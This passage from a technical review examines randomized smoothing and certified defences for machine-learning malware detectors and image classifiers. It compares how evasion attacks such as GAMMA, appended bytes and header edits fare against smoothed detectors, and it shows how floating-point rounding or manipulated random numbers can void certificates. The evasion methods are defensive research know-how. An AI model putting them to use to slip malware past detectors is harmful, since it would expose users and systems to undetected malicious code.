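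Gibert and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could defeat their detector by adding a payload about as large as the original file. They argue that the detector still forces attackers to add far more than the few hundred bytes that can be enough against other detectors. Ponte and colleagues suggest that inserting parts of legitimate programs into malware fills many chunks with harmless-looking content and so sways the majority. A better base classifier would not solve this, because it may be right to call such a chunk harmless. The problem is the majority vote, which lets harmless chunks outvote malicious ones. This could also happen without deliberate evasion, when a small piece of malicious code sits inside a large ordinary program.

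A detector could instead flag any file with at least a fixed number of chunks classified as malicious. Adding chunks can't reduce that number, so an aligned insertion of any length could lower it only by changing the few existing chunks it touched. But long harmless files would cause more false alarms. If the base classifier wrongly flagged 1% of harmless chunks, it would flag about 20 of the 2,048 chunks in a harmless 1 MB program.

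Gimenez and colleagues make a related choice with their monotonic detectors, noting that most methods with guaranteed robustness assume a small change. But ignoring evidence that a file is harmless can greatly reduce accuracy. Saha and colleagues tested a version of MalConv with non-negative weights, which are meant to stop added harmless content from lowering the malware score. Its clean accuracy was 88.36%, about ten points below ordinary MalConv and below every DRSM detector they tested.

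## Do smoothed malware detectors withstand actual evasion attacks?

Smoothing makes many published attacks less successful, but it often fails against attackers who add large amounts of content from harmless programs. In some tests, smoothed detectors even did worse than undefended ones. Many of these attacks make changes far larger than the certificates cover, so researchers can only measure robustness to them by experiment. The results depend heavily on whether the testers adapted each attack to smoothing.

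### Which attacks the certificates cover

The published attacks fall into four broad families:

- Appended content: the attacker adds bytes at the end of the file or fills unused space inside it. Voting over windows or chunks can cover thousands of such bytes if they lie in one or a few blocks, but deletion smoothing covers a few hundred at most.
- Header changes: the attacker overwrites header fields that don't affect how the program runs. The two attacks of this kind that Huang and colleagues examined usually change few enough bytes to lie within the typical radius of deletion smoothing at a 99.5% deletion rate. Window and chunk voting cover them too, unless the vote is close.
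- Inserted benign material: the attacker copies content from harmless programs into the malware, as in an attack called GAMMA. These insertions are usually far too large for deletion smoothing. Chunk voting with aligned sections covers them if they are well short of the file's own length, while the proof for DRSM covers them only if they don't shift the rest of the file.
- Rewritten instructions: the attacker replaces instructions with equivalent ones or moves pieces of code elsewhere. These changes affect many places at once and usually fall outside all the certificates.

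### Attacks on deletion smoothing

Huang and colleagues attacked their own detector with 500 malicious files from Sleipnir2 and 100 from VTFeed. They ran each attack five times per file, for up to 200 rounds, and counted a success if any attempt made the detector label the file benign.

Two of the six attacks use gradients, calculated from the network's internals, to find the byte changes that would lower the malware score fastest. This doesn't work directly on a smoothed detector, because most small changes don't change the majority vote. Huang and colleagues therefore replaced the votes with average scores. They also moved the deletions to just after the layer that turns bytes into numbers, which gives the same result as deleting the bytes themselves.

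A second test used a transferred attack, in which they took files optimized against undefended MalConv and tried them on the smoothed detector. The table gives attack success rates in percent, so lower is better for the defender. In the "full knowledge" rows the attacker uses gradients, and in the other rows it only queries the detector.

| Attack | Sleipnir2, undefended | Sleipnir2, smoothed | Sleipnir2, transferred | VTFeed, undefended | VTFeed, smoothed | VTFeed, transferred |
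|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved code, full knowledge | 73.8 | 56.7 | 0.4 | 94.1 | 74.5 | 0.0 |
| Unused space, full knowledge | 57.9 | 85.3 | 2.9 | 96.0 | 43.9 | 1.0 |
| Old MS-DOS header | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Other header fields | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Moved code, queries only | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GAMMA | 99.2 | 54.1 | 99.6 | 76.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

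Huang and colleagues report that smoothing gave the lowest success rate for four of the six attacks. One of those four is a tie at zero, and for the other header fields the difference is about three files in 500 and one in 100. Smoothing helped most clearly against attacks that move code, but an attacker with full knowledge still got about three quarters of the VTFeed files past the smoothed detector.

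Smoothing gave no real protection against GAMMA on Sleipnir2. Files optimized against undefended MalConv fooled the smoothed detector 99.6% of the time, so an attacker could simply use those. GAMMA succeeded only 54.1% of the time when it attacked the smoothed detector directly, compared with 99.2% against undefended MalConv, because it failed to find evasive changes that existed.

With the two full-knowledge attacks, transferred files succeeded against the smoothed detector in less than 3% of cases, while adapted attacks succeeded in 44% to 85%. Testing only transferred files would have made the detector seem almost immune to these attacks.

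Huang and colleagues ran these attacks against a model with a 97% deletion rate, which certifies robustness to changes of at most 22 bytes. The attack on the old MS-DOS header changed a median of 58 bytes, so it usually fell outside the certificate, but it never succeeded. They did not attack the version with 99.5% deletion, which produced their main certified results.

### Attacks on window voting

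Saha and colleagues tested DRSM against nine attacks, using 200 malicious files that the detector under attack had originally caught. A majority vote has no useful gradient, so they calculated gradients through the base classifiers.

An attack that appends bytes evaded MalConv on 82.5% of files, compared with 10% for DRSM with four windows and 7% with eight. An attack that moves code evaded MalConv in 89.5% of cases and DRSM in 1% to 42%, depending on the number of windows. DRSM's protection against the second attack is surprising because its certificate doesn't cover such scattered changes. Saha and colleagues suggest that the changed bytes end up in different windows, so they influence the majority vote less than they would a single prediction.

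The most successful attack extended the MS-DOS header to make room for new bytes. It fooled MalConv in 98% of cases and DRSM in 1% to 72%. The proof doesn't apply to this attack because the extension shifts the rest of the file. Saha and colleagues still class it as fully within their threat model because the new bytes form one block.

None of the gradient attacks succeeded in more than about 5% of cases against detectors with 16 or more windows. But those detectors are also less accurate than MalConv on unaltered files.

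The low success rate for appended bytes probably depends on how many bytes the attacker adds. A 200 KB program fills only part of the first of DRSM's eight windows, and zeros fill the rest. An attacker who appended 1.8 MB could choose the contents of the other seven windows and so control most of the votes.

### Three kinds of smoothing under the same attacks

Gibert and colleagues compared chunk voting with hiding and deleting bytes, using 500 malicious files and an attacker who sees only the detector's score. For each file, a genetic algorithm kept ten variants and improved them for up to 50 rounds. The table shows the percentage of malware that each detector still caught, with MalConv as the base classifier and 512-byte chunks. The last column gives the certified accuracy of chunk voting for changes of that kind and size.

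| Attack | Undefended | Hidden bytes | Deleted bytes | Chunk voting | Chunk voting, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2 | 97.6 | 97.8 | 96.8 | – |
| 10,000 bytes at the end and in unused space | 85.0 | 90.0 | 73.8 | 95.8 | 95.4 |
| 4,096 bytes after the headers | 35.6 | 49.2 | 77.2 | 96.6 | 96.6 |
| GAMMA, ten sections | 26.2 | 24.2 | 91.8 | 96.2 | 93.4 |
| Bytes added to existing sections | 22.2 | 25.2 | 68.6 | 96.0 | 90.4 |
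| All of these combined | 33.0 | 25.0 | 66.0 | 85.2 | 81.6 |

Chunk voting did best against every attack. Deletion smoothing beat undefended MalConv in all but the 10,000-byte test, where it caught 56 fewer files out of 500. Its results were more mixed with the other two base networks. When Gibert and colleagues combined all the attacks, deletion smoothing caught 66.8% of files with MalConvGCT, a later version of MalConv, compared with 81.0% for the undefended network.

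The search wasn't very thorough. Undefended MalConv caught more malware under the combined attack than when the attacker only added bytes to existing sections, even though the combined attack also added those bytes. Chunk voting is also harder for a genetic algorithm to attack, because the voting score changes only when a whole chunk gets a new label. An attacker who knew how the voting worked could therefore probably do better. The figures in the certified column limit how much better, because they account for any content of the same size in the same places. The certified figures for insertions are slightly too high, however, because of the vote missing from the theorem.

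All the test files were malware, and Gibert and colleagues did not set the detectors to a common false alarm rate. A detector could therefore have outperformed the others partly because it was more likely to flag any file, malicious or not.

### Was the deletion rate 3% or 97%?

Gibert and colleagues say they deleted each byte with a probability of 3%, "as in their original papers". But Huang and colleagues used deletion rates from 90% to 99.9%, including 97% in their attack tests. At 3%, the certificate formula gives a radius of zero even for a unanimous vote.

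The running times suggest that the figure is not a slip of wording, though it could be one, since deleting 97% of a file leaves 3%. Classifying a file from 20 copies took 0.27 seconds with MalConv and 1.33 seconds with the slower MalConvGCT. Making the copies takes the same time for both networks, so that step took at most 0.27 seconds. MalConvGCT therefore spent at least 1.05 seconds classifying the 20 copies, or 0.053 seconds each, compared with 0.058 seconds for a whole file. Copies with 97% of their bytes missing should have taken much less time, unless the program padded them back to full length.

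The question remains open. Gibert and colleagues planned to release their code once the paper was accepted, but they list it only as a preprint. If they deleted only 3%, their results don't apply to deletion smoothing at the rates for which it offers a certificate. Even so, Huang and colleagues' own test at 97% shows that deletion smoothing can make this type of attack easier. On Sleipnir2, an attack that filled unused space succeeded on 85.3% of files with smoothing and 57.9% without it.

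### A benchmark from 2026

In EXE-Bench, the broadest recent comparison, Ponte and colleagues attacked 5,000 malicious files by overwriting the MS-DOS header, inserting bytes after the headers, or adding sections from harmless programs with GAMMA. Their robustness score, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the area under the curve of detection rate against the number of changed bytes. In the table, "chunks" are pieces of a fixed length, while "windows" are the pieces made by dividing each file into a fixed number of parts.

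| Base network | Undefended | Deleted bytes | Hidden bytes | Chunks | Windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBDnn | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| MalConv | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| NGramConv | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| AvastConv | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Smoothing helped the two weakest networks, except NGramConv on hidden bytes, but lowered the scores of the two strongest. BBDnn reads only the first 100 KB of a file, and Ponte and colleagues suggest that much of the inserted material lies beyond that point. An unsmoothed detector that combines decision trees on EMBER features had the best score, 0.80.

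The curve extends to several megabytes of changes, so the few hundred bytes that deletion smoothing certifies barely affect the score. The score mainly measures resistance to bulk insertion, where smoothing is weakest.

Ponte and colleagues attacked the undefended detectors directly but tested the smoothed ones only with transferred files, because direct attacks needed too much computation. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025), which examines other kinds of defence, calls testing a defence against attacks not designed for it necessary but insufficient, since the defence may still fail against adapted attacks. Relying on transferred files may matter less for GAMMA, since Huang and colleagues' transferred files did at least as well as their direct attack. For the smoothed versions of BBDnn and MalConv, adapted attacks could only have widened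 the gap.

EXE-Bench isn't fully independent, because three of its eight authors also helped develop chunk voting. But its results are unfavourable to chunk voting, so bias towards that method can't explain them.

### Do attackers need to keep their changes small?

A certificate that counts changed bytes is most useful if attackers have a reason to change few of them. Gimenez and colleagues argue that they don't, since nobody looks at a program's bytes, and that attackers are limited instead by the kinds of change they can make. Adding a megabyte to a program can be easier than removing one imported function, which the program borrows from Windows or another library. Ready-made tools can add sections automatically, but removing an import requires the source code, which criminals who rent malware from its developers may not have.

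Huang and colleagues reply that the number of edits tracks the attacker's effort. This is plausible for attacks that move code piece by piece, but it doesn't fit GAMMA, which changed a median of 2.1 MB, compared with 17 bytes for the attack on header fields. GAMMA could stop as soon as it succeeded, while the header attack always ran for its full 200 rounds. GAMMA therefore needed no more rounds than the header attack, even though it changed about 120,000 times as many bytes. Huang and colleagues accept that changes of millions of bytes arguably fall outside their threat model.

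Some attackers may still have reason to keep their changes small. GAMMA includes an optional penalty for adding too much material, which Ponte and colleagues turned off to make the attack as strong as possible. Attackers can also overwrite only so much of a program before it stops working. But if they can add megabytes with little downside, a certificate for a few hundred bytes only rules out the smallest attacks.

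The amount added may also explain why results for GAMMA vary so much. It succeeded against undefended MalConv in 24% of cases in Saha and colleagues' test and in 99.2% on Sleipnir2. No certificate holds against an insertion as long as the file, yet chunk voting certified 93.4% in Gibert and colleagues' test, so the inserted material must usually have been much smaller than the file. When they raised the amount to the file's full length or more, chunk voting's accuracy dropped considerably.

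### Detectors whose malware score cannot fall

Instead of limiting the size of a change, Gimenez and colleagues limit its type. They start with a list of transformations available to the attacker and require that no sequence of them, however long, can turn a "malicious" verdict into "benign". Two conditions are enough to guarantee this:

1. None of the transformations can lower any of the features that the detector measures.
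2. The detector is monotonic, which means that its malware score never falls when features rise.

Suppose a malicious program has five sections and 80 imported functions, and the detector uses only these two numbers. If the attacker adds ten sections and 20 imports, the numbers rise to 15 and 100. The score stays the same or goes up, so the program remains above the threshold. The same would be true if the attacker added a thousand sections.

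The guarantee works in one direction only. It doesn't stop anyone from making a harmless program look malicious.

Many common features, such as byte shares, fail the first condition because adding bytes can lower them. Gimenez and colleagues therefore chose 40 features that are hard to reduce without the source code, such as the numbers of sections and imported functions. They also included signs of tampering, such as a missing digital signature.

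They tested detectors on harmless programs and on malware families absent from the training data. They measured detection by the AUC, the probability that a random malicious file gets a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 50%. To measure robustness, they ran eight attacks, each limited to 60 seconds, on 200 malicious files that the detector had caught. They then counted the files that the detector still caught under all eight attacks. All figures are percentages.

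| Features | Detector | AUC | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 chosen by hand | Monotonic boosted trees | 76.2 | 100 |
| 40 chosen by hand | Ordinary boosted trees | 92.3 | 99.0 |
| 40 chosen by hand | Random forest | 94.6 | 98.5 |
| EMBER | Monotonic boosted trees | 92.7 | 73.5 |
| EMBER | Ordinary boosted trees | 97.5 | 75.0 |

Going from ordinary trees on EMBER features to monotonic trees on 40 chosen features raises robustness from 75% to 100% but lowers AUC by 21 points. The choice of features accounts for almost all of the gain in robustness. Ordinary trees on the same 40 features had an AUC of 92.3%, and only two of the 200 files evaded them.

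Monotonicity therefore lowers AUC by 16 points on these features and prevents two files from evading detection in this test, too few to rule out chance. It also provides a proof that extends to attacks nobody has tried yet. It gives no such proof on EMBER features, because attackers can lower many of them, and robustness there was slightly worse than without monotonicity.

The method itself causes the loss of AUC. If harmless programs tend to import more functions than malware, an ordinary detector can use that as evidence of harmlessness. A monotonic detector has to ignore it, because an attacker could add imports to imitate a harmless program.

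The proof also depends on the list of transformations, which Gimenez and colleagues say developers must keep up to date as attackers gain new abilities. Packing, which compresses a program and restores it only when it runs, already looks like a problem. It usually hides most of the program's imports and doesn't require the source code. If the detector counts imports, packing can lower that count and break the first condition.

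A detector designed to be monotonic may not be monotonic in practice. Saha and colleagues found that the version of MalConv with non-negative weights did badly against attacks that only query the detector, despite its reputation for robustness. Gibert and colleagues point to a possible cause. If such a network calculates separate "malicious" and "benign" scores and then compares them, added bytes can raise the benign score and so lower the probability of malware, even with non-negative weights.

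### Learning robust features from attacks

Choosing features by hand requires an expert. Gimenez and colleagues also tried two ways of using 1,033 examples of altered malware to select features automatically. The simpler one compares each altered file with its original and discards every EMBER feature whose value fell in any of the examples.

The other, called ERDALT, can combine features instead of discarding them. Suppose an attacker replaces calls to one Windows function with calls to an equivalent one. The count of calls to the first function falls and the count for the second rises, so neither is reliable alone, but their sum stays the same. ERDALT learns such combinations in the first layer of a neural network. Training penalizes any combination whose value decreases under the known attacks, and the layers above are monotonic.

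| Method, on EMBER features | AUC | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 91.6 | 82.0 |
| ERDALT | 93.0 | 96.0 |
| ERDALT with adversarial training | 85.5 | 100 |
| Discarding features, monotonic boosted trees | 86.7 | 100 |
| Discarding features, ordinary boosted trees | 93.8 | 100 |
| Discarding features, random forest | 95.2 | 100 |

ERDALT improved on the ordinary network in both respects, but discarding features and using a random forest did better. The random forest has no certificate because it isn't monotonic. The altered training files and the test attacks came from the same software package, so the 100% results don't show how these detectors would perform against a new type of attack.

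Gimenez and colleagues describe ERDALT as empirically robust, not certified. They prove that it would be robust if the training examples included every possible change to the features and each transformation always changed them by the same amount. EMBER features don't meet the second condition, because adding the same 10,000 bytes changes the proportions of byte values much more in a small file than in a large one.

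## What does a smoothed classifier cost to run, and can its implementation void the guarantee?

A smoothed classifier runs its base classifier many times for each input, from about 20 times for a quick prediction to 100,000 for a typical image certificate. Chunk voting takes much less computation because it reads each part of a file only once. Faulty software can void a certificate even when the mathematics is correct. Ordinary rounding in computer arithmetic is enough, although the clearest examples involve classifiers built for the purpose.

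### Time per input

Predicting a label takes fewer runs of the classifier than certifying it. Huang and colleagues use 1,000 copies of a program to predict its label and another 4,000 to certify the prediction. A developer who only wants to know the certified accuracy on a test set needs to run certification once, before release. A deployed system needs to certify every input only if it uses the certified radius to make decisions.

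Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, timed image certificates on one graphics processor (GPU). With a 110-layer network, 100,000 noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 picture took 9.8 seconds. With a 50-layer network, 10,000 copies of an ImageNet picture took 8.7 seconds, so 100,000 would take about 87 seconds. At the ImageNet rate, the GPU could process only about 38 copies of each picture from a camera that takes 30 a second. Even if all 38 votes agreed, the certified radius would be just under one sigma at 99.9% confidence.

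For program files, making the copies can take longer than classifying them. Huang and colleagues needed 8.8 seconds to make 1,000 copies of a 1 MB file at a 99% deletion rate, but their GPU classified all of them in 0.04 seconds. They made the copies on a CPU and note that parallel processing or a GPU could speed this up. Drawing the gaps between surviving bytes at random might also help, because it takes only about 10,000 random numbers per copy, while deciding separately whether to keep each byte takes about a million.

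Certifying the whole Sleipnir2 test set at a 95% deletion rate took 65 hours, or about 17 seconds per file. The undefended detector classified the same files in five minutes. Certification took 210 hours when bytes were hidden instead of deleted, partly because the copies stay at full length. Smoothing slowed training less. Each pass through the training data took about as long with deletions as without, but the smoothed model needed about 50 passes to converge, compared with 15 for the ordinary model.

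Gibert and colleagues timed several detectors on one machine. The table gives milliseconds per file.

| Detector | MalConv, main processor | MalConv, GPU | MalConvGCT, main processor | MalConvGCT, GPU | AvastConv, main processor | AvastConv, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 13 | 21 | 58 | 9 | 54 | 12 |
| Deletion, 20 copies | 274 | 28 | 1,327 | 41 | 1,275 | 30 |
| Deletion, 100 copies | 1,424 | 147 | 7,308 | 325 | 5,411 | 221 |
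| Chunk voting | 54 | 24 | 554 | 41 | 673 | 22 |

On a CPU, deletion smoothing with 20 copies took 21 to 24 times as long as the undefended detector, and chunk voting took 4 to 12 times as long. Gibert and colleagues conclude that randomized smoothing is too slow for real-time detection. In their GPU tests, though, 20 copies took at most 41 milliseconds. The timings may come from copies with only 3% of their bytes deleted, and if so, heavier deletion would leave the network less to process.

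Chunk voting splits a 1 MB file into 2,048 chunks of 512 bytes and classifies each one. That is about twice as many calls as Huang and colleagues make for a prediction, but each call is short and together they cover the file exactly once. The same votes give both the label and the certificate, so certifying takes almost no extra time. Byte deletion has to rely on sampling because a file of n bytes has 2^n possible deletion patterns, far too many to evaluate for any real program.

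### Reducing the number of samples

An image classifier that must certify only one fixed radius often needs far fewer than 100,000 samples. For example, 95 votes out of 100 are enough to certify a radius of one sigma at 99.9% confidence.

If the first 100 votes fall short, the system may draw more copies, but it can't keep going until the count looks good enough, because every extra check is another chance to be misled by luck. One solution is to fix the checks in advance and divide the failure probability between them. For example, a system could allow 0.0005 for a check after 100 copies and 0.0005 for a second check on 10,000 new ones. The first check would then require 96 votes instead of 95.

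Byte deletion needs fewer samples than Gaussian noise because the deletion rate already limits the certifiable radius. The table shows the largest certifiable radius at a 99.5% deletion rate, where the limit is 138 bytes.

| Unanimous votes | 95% confidence | 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 89 | 46 |
| 100 | 126 | 113 |
| 1,000 | 137 | 135 |
| 4,000 | 137 | 137 |

At Huang and colleagues' confidence level of 95%, 1,000 unanimous votes therefore certify as much as 4,000 unanimous votes do. The larger sample is more useful when some copies get the wrong label.

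Running the copies in parallel shortens the running time but doesn't reduce the total computation. Cullen and colleagues note that smoothing is well suited to this, because any number of GPUs can share the copies and each needs only enough memory to hold the model. They also complain that papers rarely compare the resources that different certification methods need. Lin and colleagues' approximate method does reduce the total computation.

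### Error rates over millions of scans

At a failure probability of 0.001 per certificate, ten million scans produce at most an expected 10,000 faulty certificates. At Huang and colleagues' 0.05, the limit rises to 500,000. A certificate is faulty when the sample overstated the vote share and therefore the radius, which does not necessarily mean that a successful attack exists.

Making such errors much rarer reduces the certified radius only slightly. With a failure probability of one in ten million, we should expect at most one faulty certificate in ten million scans. For 4,000 unanimous votes at a 99.5% deletion rate, this lower failure probability reduces the radius from 137 bytes to 136. For 100,000 unanimous votes with Gaussian noise, the radius falls from 3.81 sigma to 3.60.

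These averages don't show whether the errors occur together. To save time, Voráček and Hein suggest drawing one set of noise and using it for every image. Each certificate still has the stated failure probability, but the failures are no longer independent, so one unlucky set of noise could produce many faulty certificates at once. The stated probability also holds only if nobody chose the image to suit the noise. An attacker who obtained the stored noise could search for images on which it produces a misleading vote.

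### How rounding can break the Gaussian proof

The Gaussian theorem assumes exact numbers, but computers usually store pixel values and noise as *floating-point numbers*, which have a limited number of digits. After adding noise to a pixel, the computer rounds the sum to the nearest number it can store. The rounded sum can reveal the original pixel value.

Voráček and Hein illustrate this with a very coarse number format in which −4.5 and −4.25 are neighbours. Adding them to 6.5 gives 2 and 2.25. The format can also store 2.125, but no number in the format produces it when added to 6.5. A classifier can therefore use 2.125 to rule out 6.5 as the original value. The theorem relies on noisy copies of similar inputs being hard to tell apart, and rounding can make that false.

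They used this effect to build a classifier for a single pixel, with a sigma of 0.5. It tests whether its input could be a noisy copy of 210/255, or about 0.82. Essentially all noisy copies of that value passed, but only 46% of the noisy copies of 0 did. The standard procedure certified a radius of 1.9 around 0.82, yet the smoothed classifier gives a different answer at 0, which is well inside that radius.

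The effect is stronger in whole images because each pixel provides another clue. For a typical CIFAR-10 picture, Voráček and Hein could find a second picture that differed by at most two grey levels per value. The chance that a random noisy copy of one could also come from the other was about two in ten million. They then built a classifier that had 100% certified accuracy at radius 3 on 1,000 pictures from a two-class version of CIFAR-10, even though every picture had an adversarial example within a distance of 1.

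A dishonest company that knew the test pictures could exploit this to pass a robustness test. Its classifier could recognise those pictures, produce false certificates for them and behave normally on everything else. Voráček and Hein compare the risk to the diesel scandal, in which cars detected laboratory tests and reduced their emissions.

There is much less evidence that rounding affects ordinary networks. When Voráček and Hein replaced the standard procedure with one that is safe from rounding errors, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 changed by at most one percentage point. They point out that failing to find a false certificate does not prove that none exists.

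*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) reports attacks on ordinary smoothed networks trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. With a sigma of 7 and 100 noisy copies, the attacks found a label change within the certified radius for 21% of the certified images. Voráček and Hein could not reproduce the result and suspect sampling error. The attack tried 1,000 altered versions of each image and accepted any change in the majority label, so some changes could have occurred by chance. The success rate also fell to 4.8% with 10,000 copies, which fits the sampling error explanation because extra copies reduce sampling error but not rounding error.

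Jin and colleagues' attacks on simple linear classifiers are more convincing because they involve no random sampling. In one example, the certified radius was about 333.6, and an attack succeeded with a change that was smaller only in the 13th decimal place. They propose *interval arithmetic*, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit and rounds both outwards. Reporting the lower limit of the radius stopped all their attacks on random linear classifiers. This method corrects errors in calculating a radius, but doesn't by itself restore the overlap that smoothing loses when the computer rounds the noisy copies.

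### A repair that uses whole numbers

Voráček and Hein's solution avoids floating-point numbers when adding the noise. An image file already stores each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so their procedure works as follows:

1. Treat rounding to the nearest whole number as the first step of the base classifier. The Gaussian theorem allows any base classifier, so it still applies.
2. Calculate, to high precision, how often a Gaussian random number rounds to each whole number.
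3. Use random integers to draw whole-number noise with these probabilities.
4. Add the noise to the pixel values. Computers add whole numbers of this size exactly, so no new rounding occurs.

Standard software also makes small errors when it generates Gaussian noise, so rounding the noisy picture at the end would not be enough. With 64-bit random integers, the new method draws all the noise for 100,000 ImageNet copies correctly with probability above 99.9996%. On the single-pixel example, its certified radius is 0.6, which no longer reaches the value with the other label.

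The repair adds almost no time if all images use the same noise. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 9.87 seconds instead of 9.82, and an ImageNet image took 8.67 instead of 8.65. Drawing new noise for each image raised the times to 31.7 and 129 seconds. A system that receives images one at a time could load stored noise instead, which took 10.5 and 12.4 seconds, but it would have to keep that noise secret.

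Privacy researchers had met a similar problem in 2012, when Ilya Mironov showed that the last digits of floating-point noise could undermine differential privacy, the theory behind the first smoothing certificates. Later privacy software corrected for this flaw.

### Weak or manipulated random numbers

Even the repaired procedure needs fair random bits. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) describes two attacks on randomized smoothing by someone who can influence the random number generator. The first replaces the noise distribution. The second is harder to notice because it changes only one bit in every 64, deep inside the generator. The paper concludes that current randomness standards don't protect machine learning well enough from such attacks.

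If the software calculates radii for a sigma of 0.5 but the generator produces noise with a sigma of 0.25, every reported radius is twice as large as the theorem supports. Similarly, byte-deletion software that uses a deletion rate of 99.5% in its calculation could report a radius of 137 bytes, but if the real rate is 99%, the formula supports at most 68.

Predictable random numbers can also make a smoothed detector easier to attack. Huang and colleagues' threat model lets the attacker know the source of randomness. This doesn't affect a certificate for the ideal classifier, but it matters for a detector that estimates the vote from 1,000 copies. At a 99.5% deletion rate, each byte survives in about five of those copies on average, but in a 1 MB file, more than 200 bytes survive in at least 15. An attacker who could predict which ones could affect half the copies by changing fewer than 50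 bytes, compared with about 138 without that knowledge. Drawing new, secret random numbers for each scan prevents this.

### Which problems remain for program files

Byte deletion avoids the rounding problem that affects Gaussian noise. It leaves the surviving bytes unchanged, so two files that share a sequence can produce identical random copies, as the proof requires. Sampling error and the quality of the random numbers still matter.

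Shortening a file before smoothing it can also void the guarantee. Suppose a detector cuts long files to 2 MB and then deletes random bytes. If an attacker inserts 100 bytes at the front of a longer file, another 100 are cut from the end. The shortened file can then differ from the original shortened version by up to 200 edits, which a certified radius of 137 bytes would not cover. Deleting bytes before shortening the file avoids the problem, because the shortening then counts as part of the base classifier.

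Smoothing also requires the base classifier to treat each randomized copy of an input independently of earlier ones. Voráček and Hein give the extreme example of a classifier that returns one label for its first million calls and another after that. It could receive a certificate during the first million calls and later contradict it. A detector that keeps learning while it scans would be a less obvious violation.

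Classifying every chunk requires no random numbers, so there is no sampling error or failure probability. The proof still assumes that an unchanged chunk always gets the same label. Rounding could occasionally violate this, because the sum of floating-point numbers can depend on the order in which they are added. For example, in Voráček and Hein's coarse format, the same three numbers add up to 9 or 9.5. If a GPU adds numbers in a different order when the surrounding chunks change, a chunk very close to the threshold could switch labels. Developers can prevent this by processing every chunk in the same way.

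### Prototypes and products

The papers on smoothed malware detectors describe research prototypes. Huang and colleagues released their code but say the version they timed was unoptimized. They also report that many commercial malware detectors use machine learning, but that doesn't show that any of them use smoothing. The driving and medical studies used simulators and stored images.

None of this work documents an antivirus program, vehicle or medical device that uses a smoothed classifier. In 2022, Jin and colleagues knew of no deployed system with certified robustness of any kind. In 2025, Cullen and colleagues wrote that certification projects had remained low on the technology readiness scale, which runs from basic research to proven products. A company could still be using smoothing without having disclosed it.

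Cullen and colleagues recommend building shared, open software that outsiders can audit. They would model it on OpenDP, a differential privacy project whose contributors check both the code and the proofs behind it. Shared code would also make running times easier to compare. The annual competition for neural network verification already compares running times for methods that track ranges of values through a network, but it doesn't include randomized smoothing.

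## Does a certificate mean that the answer is right?

A certificate guarantees only that the classifier's answer stays the same within a certain distance of the input, and a wrong answer can be just as stable as a right one. Once the classifier is in use, nobody has the correct labels to tell right answers from wrong ones, and the inputs may differ from the test set in ways that make errors more common.

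### A classifier that ignores its input

Cullen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that ignores its input and returns one particular label with 75% probability. Its smoothed version always returns that label. A vote share of 75% certifies a radius of 0.67 sigma, so every input gets a radius of 0.34 with sigma at 0.5, or 67 with sigma at 100. These certificates are all valid because the smoothed classifier's answer never changes. On CIFAR-10, where each class makes up a tenth of the test pictures, that answer would be right 10% of the time.

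Cullen and colleagues argue that the certified radius limits how close the nearest input with a different label can be, not how close the nearest adversarial example can be, as papers often describe it. If an attacker has already altered the input to get it mislabeled, the nearest input with a different label may be one that the classifier labels correctly, and the certificate then covers the wrong label.

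A certificate for a received input shows that no attack smaller than the certified radius changed the classifier's answer. The answer may still be wrong, because the classifier may have misclassified the original input, or a real attacker may be able to change the input by more than that radius.

### Wrong answers with large certificates

In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) altered images so that a smoothed classifier gave them a wrong label with a large certified radius. The alterations were large in L2 distance, but the images still looked natural because the alterations were smooth and kept the colours balanced. One version of the attack succeeded on every validation image for which the classifier did not abstain, and a more restricted version succeeded on 98.5%.

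The certificates are still true. Two certified regions with different labels can't overlap, so the attacker has to move an image by at least the sum of the two radii. The table gives the average radii.

| Images | Sigma | Unaltered | Altered and misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
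| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that the altered images had larger radii on average, but on ImageNet this isn't true at the two higher noise levels. To save computation, they tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong labels for each ImageNet image, so a fuller search might have found larger radii.

Lecuyer and colleagues proposed, as one use of certificates, acting on answers with a large radius and passing the rest to a person. These results weaken the case for that rule. On CIFAR-10, it would tend to accept the attacker's images more often than ordinary ones, though on ImageNet with more noise it would pass some of the attacker's images to a person. Cullen and colleagues agree that attacked inputs may tend to have smaller radii, but point out that no theorem guarantees it.

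Certificates can also help an attacker. In *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that an attacker who can see a model's certificates can find smaller changes that fool the model, and they advise keeping certificates confidential. Secrecy helps less if the attacker has a copy of the model and can compute the certificates.

### Is partial protection still worth having?

One reply to these criticisms is that any improvement in security is useful, even if incomplete. In *Position*, Cullen and colleagues agree, but they think certificates are likely to produce "security theatre", which looks like protection without providing much. If developers present a certificate as a guarantee, users may assume it covers every attack and neglect other defences. Another reply is that certificates are still a tool for specialists, who can be expected to understand their limits. Cullen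 and colleagues answer that non-specialists will also rely on certificates, particularly as the systems spread.

Their argument depends on how users would react, which they did not measure. The reply also has a weakness. Smoothing usually lowers clean accuracy, so partial protection is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm than the extra errors cause. On the VTFeed programs, for example, deletion smoothing missed far more malware, and its guarantee covered at most 68 bytes.

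### When the attacker uses a different measure

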